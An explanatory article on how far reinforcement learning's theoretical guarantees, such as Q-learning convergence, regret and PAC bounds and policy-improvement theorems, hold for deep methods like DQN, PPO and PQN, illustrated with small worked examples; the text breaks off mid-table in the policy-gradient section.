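# How often reinforcement learning theory's guarantees survived the move to deep learning

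## What a reinforcement learning guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total future reward. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, and AI companies use it to turn raw language models into assistants. The field also has a large body of theory. Some theorems describe the result an algorithm eventually reaches, and others describe how much data or computation it needs to get there. Most of them cover problems small enough to write out as a table or simple enough to describe with linear formulas.

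A guarantee is a proved statement that an algorithm has a certain property whenever specified conditions, called premises, hold. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, traces the field's rapid growth to 2015, when Mnih and colleagues published DQN (the deep Q-network), which combined an older algorithm with a neural network and played Atari games at superhuman level. Since then, practitioners have kept many of the algorithms but dropped many of the premises. The theorems are still true, but they do not apply when their premises fail, so researchers have to test whether an algorithm still has the promised property.

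### Five cells in a column

A small example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview of the field, introduces most of the vocabulary. Five cells stand in a column. The learner can move up or down from the three inner cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and the episode ends when it reaches either end cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

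This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (the moves), a rule for the probability of each next state after each action, a rule for the reward, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In the column a move always works, but in general the outcome is random and the learner does not know the probabilities.

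A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always move down" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin." Comparing policies takes a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With γ = 0.9, and the best possible behavior after the first move, the Q-function of the column has six entries:

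| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 (bottom) | 0.81 | 1 |

The best policy takes the larger entry in each row, which here means going down. A policy is optimal only with respect to a given γ, because a different γ would give a different table. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, so both moves are equally good in cells 1 and 2. At γ = 1, moving up from cell 2 is worth as much as moving down, because the learner can turn round and collect the same reward later.

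The entries obey Bellman's equation. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The algorithm called Q-learning turns the equation into an update. After moving from s to s′ by action a and receiving r, the learner changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

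Here η is the step size. Murphy runs this on the column with η = 1 and all entries starting at zero. The learner is ε-greedy: it usually takes the action with the larger entry, but with probability ε it picks a move at random. The first episode ends with a step from cell 3 into the goal, and the entry for "down from 3" becomes 1. In the second episode "down from 2" becomes 0.9, in the third "down from 1" becomes 0.81, and after the fourth all six entries equal their true values. In the fifth episode the learner starts in cell 1 and, although its table is correct, moves at random up into the dead end and gets no reward.

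A bandit, named after the slot machine, is an MDP that lasts one step. If the learner starts in cell 3 and gets a single move, the column becomes a two-armed bandit in which one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In a contextual bandit, the learner first observes a situation, such as a web page with space for an advertisement, but its choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. Bandits require no planning, but the learner still has to explore because it sees only the reward from the arm it pulled.

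### From tables to networks

A table can hold the six numbers in this example, but not an entry for every possible screen of a video game. Practitioners therefore use function approximation, which computes values or policies from a shared formula with adjustable parameters. In deep reinforcement learning, that formula is a neural network. Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, whereas adjusting a shared formula can change its output for many states. This lets the learner apply experience from one state to others, but it can also introduce errors. Suppose the formula w × (cell number) replaces the "down" entries for the column. After the first visit to the goal, w = 1/3 gives the bottom cell its correct value of 1. The formula then also assigns 0.67 to cell 2 and 0.33 to cell 1, though the learner has no evidence about the value of either. No choice of w gives all three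 cells their correct values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

Bootstrapping means updating an estimate from another estimate. When "down from 2" became 0.9, the move itself had earned no reward, and the new value came from the learner's own entry for cell 3. If that entry had been wrong, the error would have spread upward. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode ends and uses the actual return. It doesn't depend on earlier estimates, but its results vary a lot from one episode to the next.

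Learning is on-policy when the data come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from a different one, such as an older version of the same policy or a human demonstrator. Q-learning works off-policy because its update uses the best next action, regardless of what the learner did next. This lets DQN store past moves in a buffer and train on them many times. However, DQN combines off-policy data with function approximation and bootstrapping, and the three together can make the estimates diverge.

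Reinforcement learning for language models also uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. For example, a policy that moves down 95% of the time has a divergence of about 0.49 from a coin toss, but the divergence in the other direction is about 0.83.

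Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from human comparisons. The developer starts with a model that can already write, collects two answers to each of many prompts, and asks people which answer is better. A second network, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice. The prediction usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise its score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model, because training on the score alone can overfit to the reward model.

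Murphy treats a single exchange of this kind as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole answer as one action. One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The Markov condition then holds exactly, because a language model's next token depends only on the text so far.

### Six kinds of promise

**Convergence.** An algorithm converges if its estimates or its policy approach a limit as experience grows without bound. Tabular Q-learning converges to Q* if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks its step size in the right way. Convergence doesn't limit the mistakes the learner makes along the way, or even after its estimates are right. If the learner in the column keeps ε at 0.1 forever, one move in twenty goes the wrong way. Even when every entry in its table is exact, it loses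 on average about 0.058 of a possible 0.81 in episodes that start from cell 1.

**Bounded regret.** Regret is the total reward lost over all episodes so far, compared with always acting as well as the best option in a stated class. For the learner just described, it grows linearly, to about 58 after a thousand episodes and 576 after ten thousand. A useful regret bound guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, for instance in proportion to √T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. This learner therefore converges but has no such bound, though letting ε shrink over time can give it one.

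**Bounded sample complexity.** Sample complexity is the number of interactions an algorithm needs before its policy is close to optimal. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the standard form. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct," if with probability at least 1 − δ it delivers a policy within ε of the best after a stated number of episodes. Here ε is a tolerance, not the exploration rate. For a table with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, that number is of order SAH³/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can do better on the hardest problem of that size. For the column, with five-step episodes and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 75,000 episodes, while Murphy's run needed four. The bound is so much larger because it has to cover the most misleading random problem with three states and two actions,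 and the column is neither random nor misleading.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that regret bounds and sample complexity (PAC) bounds guarantee different things, and that neither implies convergence. A PAC algorithm with tolerance ε may be wrong by ε/2 in every episode, and many such algorithms stop learning once they are within the tolerance. An algorithm with the best possible regret bound may still make the worst possible choice infinitely often, as long as the bad episodes become rare enough. In the paper's medical example, such an algorithm could give infinitely many patients the worst available treatment, and a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects.

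Dann and colleagues also prove that a PAC bound and a sublinear bound on expected regret can exclude each other, even in bandits with two arms. Suppose the arms pay 1/2 + ε and 1/2 on average. An algorithm with a finite PAC bound at a small enough tolerance will, with high probability, pull the worse arm only a limited number of times. But the same few results could have come from a bandit whose second arm pays 1/2 + 2ε. In that bandit, the algorithm has some chance of abandoning the better arm for good, so its expected regret grows linearly. To avoid this in every such bandit, an algorithm has to return to each arm infinitely often, and in the first bandit every return to the second arm is a mistake. Dann and colleagues resolve part of the conflict with a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes at every tolerance at once. It implies convergence and a regret bound,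 both with high probability rather than in expectation, and they built an algorithm that meets it for problems with finitely many states and actions.

**Improvement at each step** means that every new policy is at least as good as the one before. Policy iteration guarantees this when the MDP is known. Each round computes the current policy's value function, then switches each state to the action that looks best under it. Starting from "always up" in the column, the first round turns cell 3 downward, the second turns cell 2 and the third turns cell 1. The column has only eight deterministic policies and each round is a strict gain, so the process has to stop at the best one. Without such a finite list, a policy can keep improving forever and still not approach the best value. For example, its value from cell 1 could go from 0.40 to 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.575, with each gain half the last,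 and never get past 0.60. Q-learning can reach the right limit without improving at every step, because when rewards are random, one unlucky draw can make a good policy temporarily worse.

**Convergence to equilibrium.** With several learners, the best policy for each depends on the others' policies, so the target becomes an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the learner starts in cell 2 and an opponent secretly puts the reward at one end of the column before each episode. Any predictable learner loses, so in equilibrium both choose an end at random with equal probability. An algorithm that always plays the best response to the opponent's recent behavior will keep switching ends without getting closer to the equilibrium, even though each switch improves its result against that behavior.

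A **constraint satisfaction** guarantee limits something besides reward, such as the expected cost of a policy or the states it may enter. It can cover only the finished policy or every step of learning. Suppose the learner is a robot and the top end of the column is a cliff. The policy "always down" is safe, but Q-learning is not safe while it learns that policy, partly because its convergence theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. That includes moving up from cell 1, which takes the robot over the cliff. A designer who knows where the cliff is can remove that action, but this knowledge then becomes another premise of the guarantee.

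### Three senses of "survive"

A guarantee can survive the move to deep learning in three different senses. The theorem may still apply because practitioners meet its premises. The algorithm may still be in use, whether or not the theorem applies. Or the promised property may appear in measurements, whatever the reason.

DQN's update is recognizably Q-learning's, but the convergence theorem does not apply because DQN replaces the table with a neural network. Although the program learned to play well, a good score does not show that it converged to Q*, and it is weak evidence that the algorithm's mathematical properties explain its success. Castro collects cases in which tuning explains more of an algorithm's performance than its mathematical properties do. In one of them, DQN improved significantly after researchers changed only the optimizer, the routine that turns errors into adjustments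 of the network.

Four questions keep these matters separate, and they apply to every guarantee:

1. Do practitioners meet its premises?
2. Do they use its algorithm?
3. Do they observe the promised property?
4. If a premise or the property failed, did anyone notice?

The fourth is there because some failures are easier to notice than others. If a network's estimates grow without bound, somebody will stop the run. In a silent failure, a premise or the promised property fails while the measures that practitioners watch look normal.

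Several of the theory's premises are easily lost in the standard Atari set-up. Algorithms for these games are usually defined in terms of Markov decision processes (MDPs), but in practice the network receives the last four frames rather than the full state of the game. The code clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so a bonus of 1,000 points counts the same as a single point. Training maximizes a discounted return, but papers report the undiscounted score. Castro concludes that the games, as researchers use them, are partially observable, so the learner would have to infer the state from its observations. Mnih and colleagues had met the Markov condition formally by defining the state as the entire history of the game, which no implementation stores.

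Software libraries differ in when they end an episode. By default, two common libraries, CleanRL and StableBaselines3, end it when the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Castro ran DQN both ways and found a large effect on performance. A researcher who looks at only one learning curve would not notice this effect, because the score can rise under either rule.

### Three ways to lose a premise

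The most visible change is in the function class, the set of formulas that the learner can use. A proof may assume a table, or values that are linear in known features, while the practitioner uses a network. Steier warns against quoting sample-complexity bounds for linear problems when the features come from a deep network. Those bounds assume that the true rewards and transitions are linear in the features, and there is no reason to believe this for an arbitrary network, so the resulting number can produce "misleading confidence." The column with its single parameter w is a small example of the same error. Steier proposes testing the assumption by fitting the value function on data from a random policy and measuring how badly it violates Bellman's equation on held-out data. If the violation grows with the length of the episode, the linear assumption is wrong.

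The code can also drop a premise of the proof. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, a method for improving a policy in steps of limited size. Its theory concerns the largest KL divergence between the old and new policy in any state, but enforcing a limit in every state is impractical, so the program limits the average instead. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) points out that the theory also suggests a penalty on the divergence, whereas TRPO imposes a hard limit because no single penalty weight works well across different problems. Limiting the average may be harmless, since it performed about as well as limiting the maximum in the TRPO experiments, but those results cover only certain tasks and do not extend the proof to the program.

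The hardest change to spot is in a constant. The code may look just like the algorithm in the proof, except that it uses a convenient number where the proof requires a particular one, usually because the required number makes learning very slow. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* says that the penalty coefficient the theory recommends would make the steps very small. In a related bound from Murphy's overview, the penalty subtracted from the expected gain has the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99, so the bound guarantees improvement only for tiny changes of policy.

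Researchers still make this trade. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) presents a newer method with its own bound, which includes the largest value that one term can take over all states and actions. That maximum can be estimated from the latest policy or tuned by hand, and the paper reports that tuning by hand helped performance. Similarly, practitioners who use SafeOpt, a method for tuning a system without crossing a safety limit, often set by hand a constant that its safety proof depends on. That constant determines how sure the algorithm has to be before it tries something that might be unsafe, whereas a poor choice of number in TRPO only loses some reward.

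## Convergence of learned value estimates

The best-known convergence theorem in reinforcement learning is for tabular Q-learning, which updates one table entry at a time, moving it toward the reward plus the discount factor γ times the largest entry for the next state.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that repeated updates bring every entry in a table of value estimates to Q*(s, a), its true value under the best policy, with probability 1. The problem must be a Markov decision process with bounded rewards and a discount factor γ below 1, and it must be small enough for the table to hold a separate entry for each state-action pair. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes η for each entry must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum.

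The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meets the step-size condition. Its sum grows without limit, so the learner can recover from any starting error. Its squares add up to about 0.64, so the noise in the updates eventually averages out. With a constant step size, the squares add up to infinity, so the estimates keep fluctuating around the right values when rewards or moves are random. Murphy's run on the column used a constant η of 1, but it still reached the exact answer because nothing in the column is random.

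The theorem holds because applying Bellman's equation to the whole table shrinks its largest error. If that error is 1 and the learner replaces every entry with its expected reward plus γ times the best next entry, the largest error falls to at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 such sweeps bring it below 0.01. This kind of operation is a contraction, and Q-learning performs a noisy version of it, one entry at a time.

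Watkins and Dayan's theorem does not require moves to be consecutive, so replaying stored moves out of order, as DQN does, does not by itself break it. Most of the theorem's other premises hold less well for DQN. The right-hand column below describes a fairly standard version of DQN that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues ran on Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018).

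| Premise | DQN |
|---|---|
| Separate entry for each state and action | No: one network computes all the values |
| Markov state | Doubtful: the network receives a few recent frames |
| Bounded rewards | Yes: the code clips them to between −1 and 1 |
| Discount factor below 1 | Yes: 0.99 |
| Every action tried infinitely often in every state | No: a run lasts about 20 million frames |
| Shrinking step sizes | No: the step size is 0.0001 throughout |

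No finite run can try anything infinitely often, even with a table, and a programmer could easily make the step size shrink. Replacing the table with a shared formula matters more, because the update may then no longer be a contraction.

### A proof that a computer has checked

Convergence proofs in this field are long, and experts have published wrong ones. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists several cases. An erratum to one paper on off-policy learning withdrew a major result, another peer-reviewed paper contained a "pseudoproof," and the second edition of a standard textbook repaired a major gap in the first.

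In November 2025 Zhang wrote convergence proofs for Q-learning and linear temporal-difference (TD) learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Linear TD estimates the value of a given policy by bootstrapping. The project is roughly 10,000 lines long, and about a tenth of them prove one identity about conditional expectations that a human reader would accept at a glance.

The Q-learning theorem that Lean checked is narrower than the one from 1992. The learner must follow one fixed policy throughout, and that policy must let it get from any state and action to any other without falling into a regular cycle. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, a range that Zhang calls an artifact of the proof technique. This schedule is closer to practice than those in many older proofs, which set each entry's step size by counting visits to that entry, something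 practitioners rarely do. But an ε-greedy learner changes its policy whenever its estimates change the preferred action, so the checked theorem does not cover even the learner in the column. Zhang expects extending the Lean framework to changing policies to take major work.

Lean has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises. It cannot confirm that a particular program meets them, and DQN does not.

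### Two states and one weight

The simplest replacement for a table of values is a linear formula, which estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of its features. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that TD learning with such a formula converges with probability 1 when the learner updates along a single endless trajectory of the policy it is evaluating. The limit may differ from the true value function, which the formula may be unable to express, but they also bound the limit's error. The guarantee depends on both the linear formula and the on-policy data, and a conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1996), discusses two counterexamples that bear on these conditions.

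A two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which van Hasselt and colleagues work through, shows how off-policy data cause trouble. State 1 has the feature 1 and state 2 has the feature 2, so a single weight w gives them the estimated values w and 2w. State 1 leads to state 2. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. Now suppose the learner updates only state 1. The target is γ × 2w, the current estimate is w, and the weight changes by

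η(2γw − w) = η(2γ − 1)w

If γ is above 1/2, the update has the same sign as w, so the weight moves away from zero from any nonzero starting value. With γ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and w = 1, the target is 1.8 and the error is 0.8, so the new weight is 1.08. The same weight also sets the value of state 2, which rises to 2.16. This raises the next target to 1.944 and the error to 0.864, so the weight grows to 1.166, and then to 1.260 on the third update. After 100 updates it is about 2,200. With γ = 0.4, the weight would instead shrink by 2% per update and reach 0.13 after 100 updates.

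On-policy data prevent this growth. Suppose state 2 leads back to itself until the episode ends. An update there changes the weight by −4η(1 − γ)w, which at γ = 0.9 undoes half the growth from one update at state 1. A learner that follows the policy passes through state 1 once and then spends many steps in state 2, so the weight shrinks. If the learner instead updates both states equally often, the weight grows whenever γ exceeds 5/6.

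### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook gave the name "deadly triad" to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. The two-state example has all three: the states share a weight, the target comes from the learner's own estimate, and the updates skip state 2. Removing any one stops the growth. For example, if the target were the actual return, it would be 0 and w would shrink.

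But avoiding the triad doesn't make learning safe once the policy can change. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give an example with on-policy data and no bootstrapping. From the starting state, the left path goes through B and D, with rewards of 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. The right path goes through C and E, with rewards of −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The formula has to give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

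If the policy goes left, the learner visits B and D and correctly values them at 0 and −1. Since C shares its value with D, the right path appears to be worth −1, and left looks better. If the policy goes right, the learner correctly values C at 2 and E at 3. Since B shares its value with E, B is now valued at 3, and left looks better again. From any starting policy, the learner ends up going left, the worse choice, and stays there. Its error on the states it visits is zero, so checking only the accuracy of its value estimates would not reveal the failure.

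### What happened on 57 games

DQN combines all three parts of the triad, yet it learned to play Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues varied each part separately. They changed the amount of bootstrapping by having the learner collect 1, 3 or 10 real rewards before relying on an estimate, and they used four network sizes. To vary how off-policy the replay was, they used seven schemes that differed in how strongly they favored moves with large errors and whether they applied a statistical correction.

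The last factor was the rule for computing the target, which had four versions. Plain Q-learning uses the network being trained both to choose the best next action and to value it. Target Q-learning does both with a separate copy, called a "target network", that the program refreshes every 10,000 frames. Double Q-learning uses the network being trained to choose the action and the target network to value it. This reduces a known upward bias, which arises because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Inverse double Q-learning swaps the two networks' roles. The options for all the factors combine into 336 settings, and the team ran each one three times on each of 57 games.

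With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Any larger estimate must be wrong, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested for estimates above this bound, which they call "soft divergence."

| Runs | Share that passed 100 |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Plain Q-learning, 1 real reward | 94% |
| Plain Q-learning, 10 real rewards | 21% |
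| Plain Q-learning, small networks | 53% |
| Plain Q-learning, larger networks | 67% |
| Inverse double Q-learning, all settings | 33% |
| Double Q-learning, by network size | about 10% at every size |

The two rules that valued actions with a target network were the most stable. More off-policy replay raised the share of diverging runs from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. These results fit the theory of the triad, but the effect of network size does not. The team had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less.

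No run diverged without limit, but in many the estimates rose above a million before falling back below 100. The team reproduced this pattern by adding a second learnable parameter to the two-state example, where the values rose sharply and then settled at zero.

No run grew "without limit" only in the sense that none produced a number too large or too ill-defined for the computer to store. The program used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each adjustment so that a weight typically moves by no more than about the step size. The weights therefore can't compound the way w did, so the absence of overflow is only weak evidence that the underlying updates were stable. The experiment also did not measure convergence to Q*, which is a much stronger property than staying finite for 20 million frames.

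### Wrong values, good play

Runs with impossible value estimates usually performed badly, but some plain Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still performed reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues infer that these runs roughly preserved the ranking of the actions, which is all a greedy policy uses. In cell 2 of the column, the true values are 0.73 for up and 0.90 for down. If both estimates were 1,000 too high, the learner would still go down. But if only the estimate for up rose, by 0.18 to 0.91, the learner would go the wrong way, even though every number in the table would look plausible.

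The quality of the policy therefore depends less on the size of the error than on whether the error differs between actions in the same state. The setting with the best overall score in the experiment used plain Q-learning, the least stable of the four rules, with 10 real rewards, a large network and uniform replay. Larger networks also played better, even though they produced more impossible values under plain Q-learning. A researcher who tuned only for score could easily choose a program with less trustworthy value estimates, and would have no reason to check them.

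*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) shows how far deep Q-learning is from meeting the conditions of the original proof. It approximates how one update changes all the values at once and finds that the change is a product of three factors: how strongly the network generalizes from one state-action pair to another, how often each pair appears in the data, and the error relative to the bootstrapped target. The paper derives a condition that makes the update a contraction. For each pair, the combined influence of all other pairs, weighted by how often they occur, may be at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the pair's influence on itself. At γ = 0.99 that limit is about 0.5%, which would rule out nearly all the generalization that makes a network useful. The paper calls the condition "extremely restrictive." The condition is sufficient but not necessary,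 so violating it does not imply divergence, though the result does not explain why DQN succeeds.

### Provable methods that few people used

Researchers have had an off-policy method with a convergence proof since 2009. Ordinary TD learning moves the current estimate toward the target without accounting for the target's dependence on the same weights. Gradient TD methods account for this dependence and use gradient descent to reduce a true measure of error. In the two-state example, the error is (2γ − 1)w, and a gradient step on half its square changes the weight by −η(2γ − 1)²w. At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.936, then to 0.876, and continues toward zero.

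When transitions are random, an unbiased estimate of the gradient requires two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state. Gradient TD avoids this requirement by training a second set of weights to predict the average error.

According to Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, deep reinforcement learning has rarely used gradient temporal-difference (TD) methods. The original versions were linear. An early nonlinear extension needed second-order derivatives, and a 2022 version removed that need but passed reward information back only one step at a time. Practitioners preferred ordinary TD because it was simple and efficient, despite the known risk of divergence.

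Elelimy and colleagues extended gradient TD to many steps and built it into PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that trains a value network alongside its policy. Their version clearly beat standard PPO on two simulated-robot tasks and matched it on two others, while running at the same speed. But they tuned their version and ran PPO with its default settings, so tuning may account for part of the gain. A second algorithm, which learns from each move as it arrives and uses no replay buffer, beat two competitors on all five games of a simplified Atari benchmark.

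This family of algorithms was designed around a convergence guarantee, but nobody has yet proved that the variant that performed best in these tests converges with a neural network. That variant adds a correction and a regularization term. The plain gradient method, which has better theoretical support, did worse.

The existing proofs also have gaps. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that gradient TD methods converge with off-policy data and nonlinear function approximation, but no one has shown that they reach the global optimum with neural networks. Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, point out that standard analyses assume a matrix built from the features is invertible, but in practice it may not be, which can make learning unstable. They add a regularization term that guarantees a unique limit without this assumption.

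### Proofs that arrived after the practice

Other theorists have started with methods practitioners already use. The target network is an obvious candidate because it greatly reduced impossible values in the Atari experiment. In the two-state example, it slows divergence but does not stop it. If the program refreshes the target only every 100 updates, the weight settles within each period at 2γ times its old value. The first 100 updates therefore take it from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 2,200. After 1,000 updates it is about 357 and still growing.

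*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) identifies conditions under which the freeze does lead to convergence. The longer the program holds the target still, the closer it comes to refitting the whole formula to each frozen target. If repeated refitting shrinks errors no matter which policies the maximum in the update switches between, the estimates converge whenever the freeze is long enough. In the two-state example, refitting does not shrink errors. Even with equal weight on both states, it multiplies w by 1.2γ, or 1.08 at γ = 0.9.

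Lee's result holds for finitely many states, a linear formula with independent features, data on every state and action, and a small enough step size. It guarantees convergence to the solution of a projected version of Bellman's equation, which may differ from Q* unless the formula meets a further condition such as Bellman completeness. Like Lee's result, earlier ones do not cover DQN. They covered only tables or fixed policies, or changed the algorithm. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), for example, describes a provably stable version of linear Q-learning that uses a target network and truncates the estimates.

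*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because its theorem concerns a neural network. The theorem relies on layer normalization, a common operation that rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. An example with one weight shows why this helps. If the current state has feature x and the next has feature y, an update changes the weight in proportion to (γxy − x²)w. With x = 1 and y = 2, this is the (2γ − 1)w from before. But if normalization keeps y between −1 and 1, the factor in brackets can never exceed γ²/4, whatever x is and wherever the data come from. At γ = 0.99, that limit is about 0.245. Adding ℓ2 regularization, a penalty that pulls the weight toward zero, then guarantees that the weight shrinks, provided the pull is slightly stronger than this limit.

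Gallici and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with a wide enough normalized layer, where the extra instability from nonlinearity fades as the layer widens. The theorem also assumes smooth activation functions, shrinking step sizes, weights confined to a bounded region, and data from a fixed distribution. It doesn't give the required width. As with linear TD, the limit may differ from the true values.

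The team tested the idea on Baird's counterexample, a small problem from 1995 designed to make off-policy TD diverge. Normalization accounted for most of the stabilizing effect, with a small ℓ2 penalty providing the rest. They then built PQN, a version of deep Q-learning without a target network or large replay buffer. It collects fresh data from many copies of the game at once. PQN reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games, and training on all 57 took about as long as a traditional DQN needs for one. Removing normalization significantly lowered its scores on a ten-game subset.

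This is the best case in the record of convergence theory explaining something that deep learning practitioners had found useful. But the algorithm as run differs from the one in the theorem. Gallici and colleagues dropped the ℓ2 penalty outside Baird's counterexample because normalization alone was enough, and PQN's data distribution shifts as its policy improves. The paper's comparison of algorithms still describes PQN as convergent and DQN and PPO as not, although that description of PQN fits the algorithm in the theorem better than the one that played most of the games.

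### The four questions

Practitioners of deep Q-learning do not meet the premises of the convergence theorems. Later work has narrowed the gap between theory and practice, but each new theorem has conditions, such as a linear formula for the value estimates or a sufficiently wide network layer, that practitioners either violate or cannot check in a working program.

Deep reinforcement learning practitioners widely use Q-learning's update, with additions like target networks that the 1992 convergence theorem does not cover. They have mostly not adopted gradient TD, which theorists designed to converge when learning off-policy.

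Estimates in the Atari experiment stayed finite, and target networks kept most of them within the range of possible values. This stability is useful but weaker than the promised convergence to Q*, which researchers usually can't check because they don't know Q* for a large problem.

Theorists noticed early that deep learning did not meet the premises of the guarantees, and the warning is now standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" among its pitfalls. Failures in a particular run are easier to miss. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms can settle on poor policies "without diagnostic indication." Van Hasselt and colleagues could detect impossible value estimates because clipped rewards gave them a limit of 100 to compare against. That check is easy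 where rewards have a known bound, but it would not have caught the failure of Young and Sutton's learner, whose estimates were exactly right for every state it visited.

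## Policy gradients and guaranteed improvement

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, whereas Q-learning derives it from estimated values. The policy is a formula, usually a neural network, with weights θ, and the learner moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected return. Theorists have proved that, under suitable conditions, learning converges to a point where the slope of the expected return is zero. Under stricter conditions, they have also proved that an update never makes the policy worse. TRPO and PPO both grew out of attempts to achieve this second guarantee at a practical speed.

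### The missing discount factor

A new policy visits different states from the old one, so it might seem that a learner would need a model of its environment to work out how a change in θ affects the return. The policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 2000, shows that it doesn't:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here J(θ) is the expected discounted return, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s. The learner can therefore play some episodes and reinforce each action according to the return that followed it. If the return is a smooth function of the weights and the step sizes shrink as they do in the Q-learning theorem, the gradient goes to zero, but the learner may still end up with a mediocre policy that no small change improves.

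The discount factor appears twice in the formula. Inside Q, it shrinks the rewards that come after an action, and in front, γᵗ shrinks the contribution of any action taken t steps into the episode. Common implementations keep the inner discount and omit the outer one. At γ = 0.99, the outer factor would give an action at step 500 a weight of 0.0066, so the later part of a long game would barely affect the correct update. An engineer who cares about the total score has a good reason to omit the factor, but the theorem then no longer applies to the update.

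*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) proves that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. The proof relies on the fact that, on a smooth surface, the eastward slope changes as one moves north at the same rate as the northward slope changes as one moves east. An update that breaks this symmetry cannot be the gradient of a smooth function.

Their example has two states and two weights. In state 1, the good action leads to state 2 and the bad action ends the episode. In state 2, the good action earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns nothing. Each weight sets the probability of the good action in its own state, p₁ or p₂. Without the outer factor, the two weights change in proportion to

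γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂ and p₁ p₂(1 − p₂)

The first expression changes with the second weight at the rate γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂). The second expression changes with the first weight at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂), which lacks the γ. At γ = 0.9 and even odds in both states, the rates are 0.056 and 0.0625. Restoring the outer factor puts a γ in both rates and makes them equal.

The omission does little harm in this example, because both weights still move in the right direction. An update can also be useful without being a gradient. Linear TD learning, for example, does not follow a gradient, but it converges with on-policy data.

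A second example from Nota and Thomas has a much worse outcome. The learner chooses twice between actions a and b, and a single weight sets the probability p of choosing a each time. The second choice also determines a large final reward.

| Action | Reward for first choice | Reward for second choice | Final reward | Total if chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
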